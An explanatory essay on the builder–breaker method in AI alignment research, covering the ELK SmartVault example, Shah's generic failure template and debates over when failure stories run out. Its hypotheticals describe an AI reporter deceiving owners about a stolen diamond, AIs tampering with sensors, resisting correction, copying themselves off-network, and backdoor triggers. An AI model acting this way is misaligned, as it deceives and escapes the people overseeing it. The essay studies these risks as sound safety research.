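# Can the failure stories against an AI alignment proposal be exhausted?

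## The builder–breaker game and its condition for success

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend. An alignment proposal is a method of building or training a system that is intended to achieve this. In one familiar proposal, people rate a system's outputs, and training pushes the system toward outputs that earn high ratings. Other proposals give the raters AI assistants, or try to extract what a system has worked out internally so that developers don't have to rely on how its behavior looks.

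Researchers can test an alignment proposal by building the system and watching what it does, or on paper, by trying to describe a plausible sequence of events in which a system built that way does something bad. Such a description is called a failure story. Writing one takes very little effort, and a good one can rule out a proposal before anyone writes any code.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described his research in 2021 as going back and forth between inventing alignment proposals and inventing stories of how they fail. His goal was a proposal for which he could no longer come up with a failure story.

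This worst-case standard is strict because most ideas for keeping AI systems in line depend on facts nobody yet has: what neural networks learn, how they behave in unfamiliar situations, and how both change as developers make the networks larger. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worried that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to devise another. For example, a method could fail this way if it relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people. So they looked for methods that would work however far developers scaled their models and whatever the models learned. They also thought the stricter standard might make the research easier in one respect, since a theorist can work through simplified cases quickly instead of waiting for experiments.

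The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its home page that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. A proposal that would work on every network trained in practice can still fail in the game because of a hypothetical counterexample.

### One round: the diamond in the SmartVault

The 2021 report presents the method as a game in which a builder offers a proposal and a breaker describes how it could fail. The report's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

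The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would judge to be good.

Many of the action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, and the predicted video would look perfect. Yet the predictor could hardly have got the video right without representing the tampering, so it contains the information the owner needs. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report this kind of knowledge honestly, including what its trainers cannot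 check.

The builder starts with the proposal most people would try first, which is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The builder trains it only on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer. For instance, a weak AI could run the vault, so that any tampering it attempts is obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter which answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

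Christiano and his co-authors found this hope reasonable at first sight. The breaker must describe a world in which it fails. There, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The net can be used to calculate how probable the unseen variables are given the seen ones. People also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

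Training in this world could produce two different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and reports where it is. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has computed. It takes the video and the action sequence, calculates what a person would conclude from seeing them, and reports that.

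People know the truth on every training question, so what a person would believe is correct and both reporters give the right answer. Training adjusts a network to reduce its measured errors, which are the same for both reporters. They differ only later, when the vault's AI finds a plan that would fool a human viewer. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the human labelers make occasional mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

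The breaker succeeds because nothing in the proposal rules out the human simulator, even though the breaker has not shown that training *would* produce it. A similar standard applies to the test case in which the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues conceded that any real predictor would reason in a far messier way, but the case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. The proposal must therefore work for such a predictor, however unlikely it is.

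They set out the steps of a round as follows, with the SmartVault moves in brackets:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy (train the reporter on questions people can answer with confidence).
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail (the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets).
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that test case (the direct translator).
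4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead (the human simulator).
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and finding an inconsistency in it, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker needs a new test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder needs a new proposal. Both sides may leave details vague as long as they could supply them if challenged, as mathematicians do in informal proofs. A breaker who can't defeat a family of proposals at once can make the builder commit to specifics, which gives the breaker more to attack.

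In the ELK game, the breaker must argue that the model understood the question, had the knowledge to answer it correctly, and still gave an unambiguously wrong answer, such as a reporter's answer that the diamond is still in the room after it has left. A case does not qualify if observers could reasonably disagree about whether the model made a mistake.

The builder's next idea in the report was to have a person operate the vault and try to deceive other people, and to use that operator's answers as the correct ones. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who happens to check three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers during training and is penalized for them. The breaker replied with a reporter that simulates an observer diligent enough to check all hundred.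 This reporter agrees with the operator every time, but it still fails when the AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder brought in AI assistants to extend what humans know. The breaker replied that the automatic process that trains a network may pick up knowledge with far less computation than any process that also explains the knowledge to people. Adequate assistants would then need much more computation than the vault's AI itself. This counts as a defeat because the builder has to offer something competitive, meaning that it needs only slightly more computation than the unsafe system it replaces. The breaker found a new failure story after each repair, even though the repair had dealt with the previous one.

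### What would count as winning

Christiano's condition for success, stated in 2021, was a competitive training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment. By egregious misalignment he meant an AI strategically deceiving its developers and resisting their attempts to correct it. A plausible story in which the method is too expensive to compete would also rule it out.

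A failure story counts as "plausible" here if its details can be filled in consistently with everything known about the world. The story can still be very unlikely, so this is a weaker requirement than plausibility in the ordinary sense. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay on the method, likewise allows any counterexample in the worst-case game, however improbable. It also describes a milder version, in which the builder claims only that failure is improbable and must state the assumptions that make it so.

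Even the weak requirement that a failure story be consistent can rule some stories out. Christiano proposed one such story against imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data well. In his story, an AI simulated the world atom by atom. This was inconsistent because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail too. Christiano then replaced the atomic simulation with an AI that reasons partly by shortcuts, using concepts that are simpler than human ones and alien to people, and the original difficulty came back. He thought this version could probably happen.

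In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a proposal for which he and others could come up with no plausible failure story. He said this guess rested largely on intuition. The intuition came partly from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where, in his experience, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to see clearly why they can't. It also came from his own work on the subject, which he had felt close to hopeless about ten years earlier but where he had since found one promising idea after another. He also saw good reason for doubt because the problem has no precise statement. Nobody had settled exactly what makes a story plausible, or which assumptions about reality a builder may rely on.

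If every proposal failed and he could think of no new ones, he would try to unify the failure stories into one general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as another kind of victory. He hoped this account would expose the fundamental difficulty, perhaps by identifying an extra assumption about the world that any working method would need. The ELK report's counterpart, for its narrower problem, is a test case that defeats every algorithm its authors can think of and undermines their sense that a solution ought to exist.

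Christiano did not expect a proof of safety. At most, he hoped for some convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure story. He thought the engineering that followed would take far more effort than the theory, and experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had anticipated. A proposal that met his condition would therefore be ready for serious testing but could still be unsafe. His wording is also ambiguous, since "we can't tell a story" might mean that nobody has found one or that none exists.

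### The aim as of 2026

The ELK report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. By 2024 the Center had dropped most of the report's approaches and was looking for a mathematical kind of explanation of why a neural network behaves as it does, one that a computer could find and use automatically. Hilton (2024), in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, still called the Center's approach "builder-breaker" and still made worst-case assumptions wherever a method depended on unknown facts about future systems.

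In June 2026, the Center's home page still stated the old standard, in an undated passage saying that its researchers are unsatisfied with an algorithm if they can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". More recent statements of the aim take a different form. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from the first half of 2026, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Because this standard is a threshold on a probability, a model could meet it even if a very unlikely failure story remained. The same account still looks for worst cases, though. It considers the possibility that somebody could scramble a network's inner workings so thoroughly that no analysis of the finished network would reveal anything, and proposes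 watching the network during training, as the structure forms.

Christiano returned to lead the Center in mid-2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This estimate concerns one research program with a deadline, and the post does not restate the 2021 condition, so the 10% is not a downward revision of his earlier 25–50%. In the discussion below the post, he said he cared most that the Center's methods would probably work even if training reliably produced systems that merely play along with their training. This is close to the old worst-case demand, except that the methods need only probably work.

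Another 2026 comment, evidently also by Christiano, appears under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical series by a former researcher at the Center. The commenter described the agenda as bolder and easier to prove wrong than a year earlier, and said that it offers a way to align systems of the current kind without promising that all future AI will be aligned. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on November 16, Patel (2026) summarized Christiano as believing that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

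None of these statements withdraws the 2021 condition or identifies a proposal that has met it. When Christiano first described the method, many people told him that his task was impossible, since any algorithm would surely go badly wrong under *some* conditions. He put the odds that they were right at roughly even. Can a proposal ever have no plausible failure stories left, or can an inventive breaker always find another?

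## What it means for no plausible failure story to remain

The answer depends on whether "no failure stories left" means that no plausible failure story exists or that nobody can think of one. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi drew this distinction in a 2021 comment on Christiano's account of his method. Shimi did not realize that Christiano meant the latter until he read the 25–50% estimate. He also doubted that the worst-case standard makes research faster. Researchers can quickly reject a proposal by inventing one failure story, but accepting a proposal requires a claim about every plausible story, which Shimi guessed nobody could make without understanding how the system behaves.

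Christiano replied that the difference would not matter until somebody had a proposal that nobody could break, at which point the game "flips around". It does matter for whether failure stories can run out, because there are at least three conditions that "no story left" could describe:

1. *Current exhaustion:* the people now playing the breaker can't think of a plausible failure story.
2. *Bounded exhaustion:* no breaker with stated abilities and a stated amount of time would find one.
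3. *Full exhaustion:* no plausible failure story exists, whether or not anyone could find it.

### How each condition can be reached and lost

Christiano's wording describes current exhaustion. In the ELK report, he and his colleagues asked for slightly more. They wanted a training strategy for which they could think of no counterexample "despite trying hard".

Whether a plausible failure story remains at a given time depends on the people looking for one as much as on the proposal, and a period without one can be brief. Christiano had no failure story left against imitative generalization after he noticed that his atom-by-atom story contradicted itself. He then thought of a version with alien concepts, although the proposal had not changed.

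ARC once ran a contest with an even lower bar. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training strategy earned at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described. An entry could win even if the judges immediately thought of a new counterexample. ARC could then post that counterexample, and later entries had to handle it too. ARC also gave four people between $1,000 and $5,000 for proposals they had made before the contest, and added the relevant counterexamples to the list.

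Better breakers can also find a plausible failure story for a proposal that had none left. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and he was hiring someone to lead that effort. Given a month, next year's models might break a proposal that survives everything today's researchers can think of.

Bounded exhaustion avoids this dependence on who is looking, but someone has to choose the bound. "Ten researchers working for a month would find nothing" is a much weaker claim than "no AI system built before 2040 would find anything". Once the breaker's abilities, time and starting knowledge are fixed, the claim is either true or false. Stronger breakers don't change whether it is true, but it may stop being useful when they arrive.

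A breaker limited to human ability is probably not capable enough for some failure stories. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay from 2021, describes ten smart people checking a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. The AI will probably find something bad that all ten miss. For stories about what such a system could do, the breaker therefore needs to be at least as capable as the system.

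A failure story is plausible if it is consistent with what is known, so the proposal and the state of knowledge together determine which stories are plausible. Full exhaustion therefore doesn't depend on the breakers, although a cleverer breaker can find more of the plausible stories.

New discoveries can't add plausible failure stories either, as long as people keep everything they already know. Any story consistent with what they know after a discovery was already consistent with what they knew before it, so the discovery may eliminate some plausible stories but can't create any. A proposal that has reached full exhaustion can lose it only if people give up something they thought they knew, such as a supposed law about how training works.

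People can still be wrong about whether a proposal has any plausible failure stories left. They may overlook a story, or believe one that contains a hidden contradiction, as the atom-by-atom story did. A proposal with no plausible failure story could therefore face objections that look convincing for years.

Safety engineers have had to make the same distinction in assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has some critical property such as safety. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed that such a case should be "indefeasible", meaning that there is no new information that would change the evaluation "(or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any)". The words in brackets change the standard from something like full exhaustion to something like current exhaustion. The reason, according to Rushby's slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, is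 that guaranteeing truth would require omniscience, so the criterion can establish only that a belief is justified.

The engineers' version is more lenient than Christiano's game, in which one surviving story is enough to reject a proposal. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use indefeasibility as the "stopping condition" for both building and assessing a case, but they allow doubts to remain if developers have identified them and are confident that they would not change the decision. However, they also expect developers to understand almost completely how their system works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

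### Listing stories and covering them

A builder can deal with failure stories one at a time. If a breaker describes a weakness in the SmartVault's camera software, the builder fixes it and waits for the next one. After any number of rounds, the builder has dealt with only finitely many stories. If there are infinitely many plausible ones, this method will never exhaust them.

An infinite supply of failure stories doesn't by itself make it impossible to exhaust them, because one argument can rule out infinitely many cases. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n. Every whole number is a possible counterexample, and nobody can check them all. But n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and either n or n + 1 is always even, so the product is always even.

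A covering argument rules out a whole class of failure stories at once. For example, there are endless stories in which an AI system copies itself to an outside computer over the internet, since the destination, timing and disguise can all vary. Developers can rule out all of them by running the system on a machine with no network connection.

Breakers can still attack the premises of a covering argument. For example, an employee might carry the files out on a drive. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* mentions the more exotic possibility that a superintelligent system could use novel physics to cross the gap, though it gives this less weight than the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky does. But the builder has only a few premises to defend, and they may rule out infinitely many stories.

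The ELK contest invited arguments of this kind. ARC listed features of a hypothetical world that make the problem hard, and asked for a strategy that would work in a world with all of them. Entrants could instead argue that some of the features were impossible or inconsistent with each other. One feature was tampering that nobody could ever discover, because it cut the cameras and machinery off from the world and substituted a convincing simulation. An argument that such tampering is impossible would eliminate every failure story that relies on it.

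ARC also described a general move for the breaker, which is to suppose that the model chooses its outputs to minimize whatever error the training measures. Countless models with different inner workings fit this description, but the builder doesn't have to discuss them separately. The builder only has to show that training wouldn't produce any such model, or that the proposal works even if it does.

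Covering arguments exhaust the failure stories only if the classes they deal with include every plausible story. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a separate claim that needs its own support. Suppose an assurance case says that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with each hazard on a list. Bloomfield and Rushby also require a claim that the list contains all the hazards, and that the argument considers them in combination as well as individually. Developers might support this claim with evidence that they diligently followed a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. If they have no support yet, Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper suggests inserting a claim that reads "something missing here" so that nobody forgets the gap.

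Whole numbers are easy to divide into a complete list of cases, because each one is either even or odd. A builder can also make any list of failure classes complete by adding "everything else", but then needs an argument that covers everything else.

### Consistent, or probable enough

Christiano's consistency standard counts a failure story no matter how improbable it is. An alternative is to count a story only if its probability is above some threshold, such as one in a thousand.

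A plausibility threshold makes failure stories easier to exhaust because it excludes far-fetched ones. But that exhaustion is also easier to undo, because new facts can easily make an improbable story more probable, though they can't make an inconsistent story consistent. A proposal could therefore have no plausible failure stories now and several later, even if nobody had made a mistake in the first assessment.

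Which standard makes sense depends partly on what the story is about. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes two situations. In the first, developers train a network, and the training process is not trying to produce a dangerous one, so what matters is how common dangerous models are among those it might produce. If half were safe, developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe model. In the second, a misaligned AI actively looks for actions that get past its overseers, so blocking most of those actions gains developers very little if the AI can find one that remains.

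Both situations arise in the SmartVault. It makes sense to ask how likely training is to produce the human simulator. But if it does, and the vault's AI searches for plans that look good to people, a sufficiently powerful search could find a plan that fools them, even if only one plan in a billion would.

The number of stories is also a poor guide to the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system contains a certain fault. If it does, the fault causes a disaster on the first day with probability 1/2, on the second day with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each day. "The disaster happens on day n" is then a different failure story for each n, with probability 0.01 × 2⁻ⁿ. There are infinitely many such stories. Only one of them can come true, so their probabilities can simply be added:

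0.005 + 0.0025 + 0.00125 + 0.000625 + … = 0.01

Only the first three probabilities exceed 0.001. Under a threshold of 0.001, a builder who takes precautions for each day separately finishes after covering three days, leaving a total risk of 0.00125. Under the consistency standard, the builder never finishes, even though the remaining risk falls below one in 100,000 after ten days are covered. An inspection that proved the fault absent would cover the whole infinite series at once.

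### Playing the game with probabilities

In the milder version of the game in Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the builder argues from stated assumptions that failure is improbable. The breaker can attack this argument with a counterexample plausible enough to show that an assumption is less certain than the argument requires, or with a case that satisfies all the assumptions and still ends badly, which shows that the reasoning is flawed.

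In Demski's coin example, the builder says that at least one coin will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten fair coins, the chance of all tails is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high to accept if the outcome is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, it is negligible. The breaker would win in both cases under the consistency standard.

Because every assumption is another way for a plan to fail, Demski wants as few as possible, and suggests counting how many could be false before the case for safety fails. Suppose a builder has three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each using a different pair of assumptions. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds. If each assumption independently had a 1% chance of being false, each argument would fail about 2% of the time, but all three would fail together only about 0.03% of the time. Demski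 warns that people can easily inflate this count by accepting weaker arguments.

One commenter objected that the game encourages researchers to abandon a promising approach because of a danger they have only imagined. For example, the commenter said, a network rewarded for approaching a diamond might come to care about diamonds or about the process that gives the rewards. The commenter thought that experiments on current systems could narrow this down considerably, and that researchers should run them before treating the danger as a reason to look elsewhere. Demski agreed that running a test can be the builder's next move, but doubted that researchers could learn much about far more capable systems by observing today's.

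Demski also pointed out that an improbable counterexample often suggests many similar ones, which could be "collectively too probable to dismiss". A threshold applied to each story separately doesn't account for this. Suppose a system contains a hidden trigger, a four-digit number that will make it fail disastrously. Each of the 10,000 possible numbers is equally likely to be the trigger, and users will eventually type in all of them. The story "the trigger is 4071" has a probability of 0.0001, which is a tenth of the threshold, and the same is true of the other 9,999 stories. None of them counts as plausible, so the proposal has reached full exhaustion before the builder has done anything, even though the system is certain to fail.

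Real cases are less extreme, but some resemble this one. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labeling an AI's training data and poisons it. The author doesn't think this is very likely, but suspects that about a hundred other scenarios are equally plausible, and thinks it is worth some people's time to prevent them all. The essay gives no probabilities, but if each of a hundred scenarios had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%.

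One remedy is to set the threshold for each story far below the total acceptable risk, as aviation regulators do. Bloomfield and Rushby say the limit for catastrophic failures of commercial airplanes is about one per billion hours of flight. Regulators apply that limit to each type of failure separately, so even a hundred types, each exactly at the limit, would together cause only about one failure per ten million hours. The remedy works only if somebody can say roughly how many types there are.

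The Alignment Research Center's 2026 plan avoids the problem by setting a limit on the total probability of failure. Developers would estimate this probability from the network's internal structure, so they could learn that it was too high without having seen the model behave catastrophically or being able to describe a single failure story.

A threshold for individual stories is also weak because a story's probability depends on how much detail the breaker leaves out. "The trigger begins with a 7" combines a thousand of the earlier stories and has a probability of 0.1, well above the threshold. "The system has a trigger" has a probability of 1. The vaguest story, "something goes wrong", is exactly as probable as failure itself. The builder therefore has an incentive to keep asking for details, and the breaker has an incentive to give as few as possible.

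## Whether one generic failure story defeats every proposal

In 2021 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarized Christiano's method for the Alignment Newsletter, which he edited, and couldn't see why the breaker would ever run out of failure stories. Shah's basic worry about AI is that developers can't fully control which patterns of thought a network learns, or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. It seemed to him that a breaker could raise this worry against any proposal. If he was right, the failure stories against a proposal could never be exhausted, whatever its details.

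### Shah's template

Christiano replied that this wasn't quite a story yet, because a story should end with something bad happening. So Shah filled it in. He assumed an AI with a wide enough range of possible actions to do harm, since developers could otherwise get safety just by restricting what it can do. His story then went like this:

1. Developers train a model M to do a task X, using an algorithm A.
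2. While designing A, they fail to consider some circumstance C.
3. The model learns a heuristic H, a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C.
4. C happens, and the model does something unsafe.

The first step is true of any proposal that involves training. Shah supported the second by pointing out that designers are limited, even with AI assistants, so they will always miss some plausible circumstance C. He thought the third step follows from the second, at least as a possibility, because any constraints the designers put on the model's thinking are untested in C. One of them might misfire there, and nothing prevents C from happening.

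Human thinking fails in a similar way, according to Shah. People are competent in particular domains and have to learn again when they take up protein folding or face a pandemic. A person teleported to a universe with different physics would die. People in strange situations may also disagree about what is good. Some would press a button that gave everyone artificial bliss forever, and others would find that abhorrent.

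Shah's story seemed to meet Christiano's consistency standard, which requires only that suitable details exist. Shah wasn't arguing that the story was probable, and he admitted that he usually couldn't say what M, X, A, C and H were if the designers had powerful AI help, because the designers could presumably think of any circumstance that he could. But he wasn't sure that Christiano's own stories were any more concrete.

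The third step is the weak point. Designers will overlook some circumstances, but it doesn't follow that the model fails in one of them. There are infinitely many whole numbers that no mathematician has ever considered, and a critic could argue in the same way that n² + n is odd for one of them. The critic would be wrong, because the proof that n² + n is always even covers those numbers too.

Shah acknowledged this exception, writing that his argument would fail if someone had a proof against misfiring that assumed nothing about the circumstances the AI would meet. He thought such a proof was close to impossible to get. Christiano doesn't expect one either, but the convincing arguments he hopes for might still cover circumstances nobody has thought of. Whether they do depends on the proposal and can't be determined in advance from Shah's template.

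### How Christiano tests a story

Christiano agreed that a story like Shah's is basically where he starts. The most trivial version is "your algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened". He described his search for failure stories as a way of finding out whether that trivial story is plausible, so a breaker who offers only the trivial story hasn't answered the question.

To answer it, Christiano usually begins by asking what kind of model the training produced. The model has to behave well on the training data and still be capable of killing people in some other situation. Then he tries to refute the story. A different model might do even better on the training data or be easier for training to find, in which case the breaker can't just assume that training produced the dangerous one. If the story survives, he adds more detail. Sometimes the details contradict each other, and he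 backtracks and tries another version. Other times he becomes convinced that the remaining details could be filled in, and he goes back to inventing proposals.

He doesn't require every detail. An argument that the details exist can be enough, such as an argument that a sufficiently large network could certainly compute some quantity. So being unable to name C doesn't automatically defeat Shah's story. But the breaker then needs a reason to think that the model fails badly in some circumstance, and "the designers must have missed something" is only a reason to think that they missed some circumstance.

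Someone testing a failure story can ask for more detail about any part of it, such as how the model reasons or why its reasoning leads it to kill people, but they can't keep asking forever. A network might have a billion parameters. Christiano pointed out that filling them in one by one would be hopeless, because working out the right values could take far more than a billion steps. So he asks for more detail a limited number of times and then admits that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion.

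Shah answered that he couldn't reproduce that discretion. He didn't know what led Christiano to disallow Shah's story but allow his own. He said they didn't really disagree, and that he was describing his own limits rather than judging how good the method was.

The problem is more serious than Shah suggested. Two careful people who stop pressing at different points can reach opposite verdicts on the same story, so whether a plausible failure story remains depends partly on who is judging. Christiano also wrote in the same discussion that he treats a story as basically plausible until proven implausible, which favors the breaker. Applied to Shah's template, this default would defeat every proposal that nobody has proved safe. The method therefore needs a rule about how much the breaker must supply before the default applies.

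### Too little detail and too much

If a generic failure story is enough to defeat a proposal, every proposal fails, including any that would work. People could tell the same kind of story about any bridge: the engineers overlooked some combination of wind and traffic, the design copes with every load they considered, and one day the overlooked combination occurs. They could have told it about every bridge that is still standing after a century.

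If only fully specified failure stories count, no breaker can complete one, so every proposal passes, even a proposal to train a superhuman system on human ratings without other safeguards.

A test that every proposal fails, or that every proposal passes, gives no information about which proposals are sound. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in ten is sound. After such a test, the chance that a given proposal is sound is still 10%. Now suppose that under some intermediate rule breakers defeat 80% of the unsound proposals and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 proposals, 9 of the 10 sound ones survive, along with 18 of the 90 unsound ones. A third of the survivors are sound, compared with only one of the 73 defeated proposals. The test is informative only because breakers defeat unsound proposals more often than sound ones, whereas a generic story defeats both equally often.

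People also demand too much detail outside the game. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called it baseless to claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 through improving itself, partly because nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replied that this argument proves too much. He quoted Nassim Nicholas Taleb on a Stone Age thinker who has to predict the future. Anyone who could describe the wheel well enough to predict it would already know how to build one. If a forecast had to include that much detail, nobody could take an invention seriously before it existed.

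Details are especially hard to supply when the AI in the story is more capable than the person telling it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this difficulty "Vingean uncertainty", meaning that people can be confident about what a more capable system will achieve but unsure how it will do so. In one of the paper's examples, an amateur playing the chess computer Deep Blue can predict losing without being able to predict any of the computer's moves. An amateur who could predict them all could play as well as Deep Blue.

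That prediction is specific because it rests on two facts about Deep Blue: it searches for winning moves, and it does this much better than an amateur. Similarly, a breaker's failure story may leave out the clever plan an AI uses to fool its overseers, because nobody could be expected to know it. But the breaker should be able to say why the AI would be looking for such a plan.

### A rule between the extremes

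An intermediate rule based on Christiano's questions could require the breaker to describe the model that training produces, explain why training would select it (or at least why training wouldn't reject it), and show how its behavior leads to harm.

The story of the human simulator in the SmartVault meets all these requirements. The breaker explained what the reporter computes, why training wouldn't penalize it, and how it would end up telling the owner that a stolen diamond is safe. Shah's template has none of these details until someone replaces its letters with specifics.

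The rule also gives the builder something specific to rebut. The builder could show that the model in the story can't exist, as Christiano did with the AI that simulated the world atom by atom. Or the builder could show that training would favor a different model, or that the behavior is harmless. The builder can answer the bare template only by showing that the whole proposal is safe.

Another commenter offered Christiano a story meant to fit every competitive proposal that uses helper models, which are AI systems trained along the way to help align later ones. In this story, the developers at some point train an egregiously misaligned helper before they have another helper that can reduce the danger. This is more specific than Shah's template because it identifies the stage at which things go wrong. A builder could answer it by describing a safe order in which to train the helpers. But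 the commenter assumed that there is no suitable helper for training to find, and supported this only with an analogy to evolution, so a builder could reasonably ask for more support.

A failure story that defeats every proposal can still be valid if the breaker can explain why no proposal escapes it. Christiano's second kind of victory is a general account of why alignment might be impossible, and such an account would defeat every proposal.

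In a discussion of the ELK report, a commenter suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people recognize, so that anyone examining its "digital brain" would find neurons for diamonds and robbers. The reply was that the best predictor might use concepts that people can't understand, so developers who skipped this requirement would get a better predictor, making the proposal uncompetitive. The commenter asked why this wasn't "a very general counterexample", since every other approach also seemed to push the AI away from whatever was simplest and fastest.

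Another participant answered that the objection applies only to proposals that change how developers train the predictor. The reporter is much smaller than the predictor. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, a method that doubles the reporter's training cost raises it to only 20% of the predictor's, which developers might well accept. So this counterexample didn't apply to every proposal, and people could identify the exceptions and explain why they were exceptions.

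The rule still leaves some discretion, because someone has to decide when to stop asking for details. The two sides could agree beforehand on how many challenges to allow, and let the builder choose which parts of the story to question. Different judges would then be more likely to reach the same verdict, but it could still be wrong, because one more challenge might have exposed a contradiction in the story.

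Another way to deal with far-fetched stories is to add an assumption that excludes them. A commenter who had designed an AI agent with three safety interlocks conceded that one can always construct a highly unlikely story in which the agent is unsafe. The commenter would explicitly assume that the relevant mispredictions are rare, then look for support in simulations and real-world experiments. This changes the standard for a failure story from consistency to probability, but it lets the two sides measure how often the mispredictions occur.

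### Vague proposals

Builders can be as vague as breakers. Christiano made this point about the "digital brain" proposal. If developers rewarded a model because examiners found interesting things inside it, he wrote, the model would grow neurons designed to look interesting. Good enough examiners might avoid this, but then the proposal would depend mostly on advances in understanding networks, which it took for granted. If the plan was for the examiners to think of something clever, the counterexample would be something like "they don't think of anything clever".

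That counterexample is nearly as empty as Shah's template, but it is a fair reply because the proposal depended entirely on the examiners having a good idea, and the builder gave no reason to expect one. The builder can improve the proposal by saying what the examiners will do. Christiano expected that any definition people could write down at the time would be easy to break, but the breaker would then have to show how it fails.

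The breaker should therefore have to give more detail when the builder has given more. Otherwise the vaguest proposals would be the hardest to defeat, because nobody can describe the model that training would produce if the builder hasn't described the training.

Another commenter on the ELK problem thought that Christiano and his colleagues had left too much unspecified. The commenter argued that a builder has to begin by stating what kind of AI the proposal defends against, because otherwise "we can always handwave away any 'solution'". The commenter thought that nobody can elicit latent knowledge from an arbitrary AI, but that it might be possible for an AI built with a particular technique and running on particular hardware. A generic story is strongest when the builder has assumed nothing about the system, because each stated assumption about how the system works gives the builder a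 way to show that some story is inconsistent.

People who accept a generic failure story may also stop looking for specific flaws. In a discussion of a different alignment plan, one commenter complained that "clever schemes are doomed" is a rule that almost always works. A person who follows it will usually be right, but a community that follows it will never find the exception, because nobody will check whether or how each scheme fails. Another commenter replied that looking for flaws isn't enough, and that people need a really good reason to believe there are none. The two commenters can both be right, because the builder needs a covering argument before anyone should trust the proposal, and the breaker still has to find a specific fault before claiming to have refuted it.

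### Whether such criticism is unfalsifiable

If critics can always find another way for a system to go wrong, perhaps nothing could prove them mistaken. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett and his coauthors run Mechanize, an AI company, and say that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

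Barnett and colleagues argued that a theory about how training works should make testable predictions about today's systems too, and that it is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it doesn't. They thought it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. They objected in particular to the book's claim that friendly behavior is weak evidence of an AI's motives because many different goals could produce it. By the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but Barnett and colleagues consider that implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

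The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a similar charge, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. In this reconstruction, he holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also thinks it is contradictory to imagine an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world but could be derailed by a bug or by blindly following rules.

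Builders are supposed to look for inconsistencies, and any story that contains one fails. But the SmartVault story doesn't contain this inconsistency. The human simulator may be extremely good at predicting what people will believe, but it reports those predictions instead of the truth, and making it more capable wouldn't fix that.

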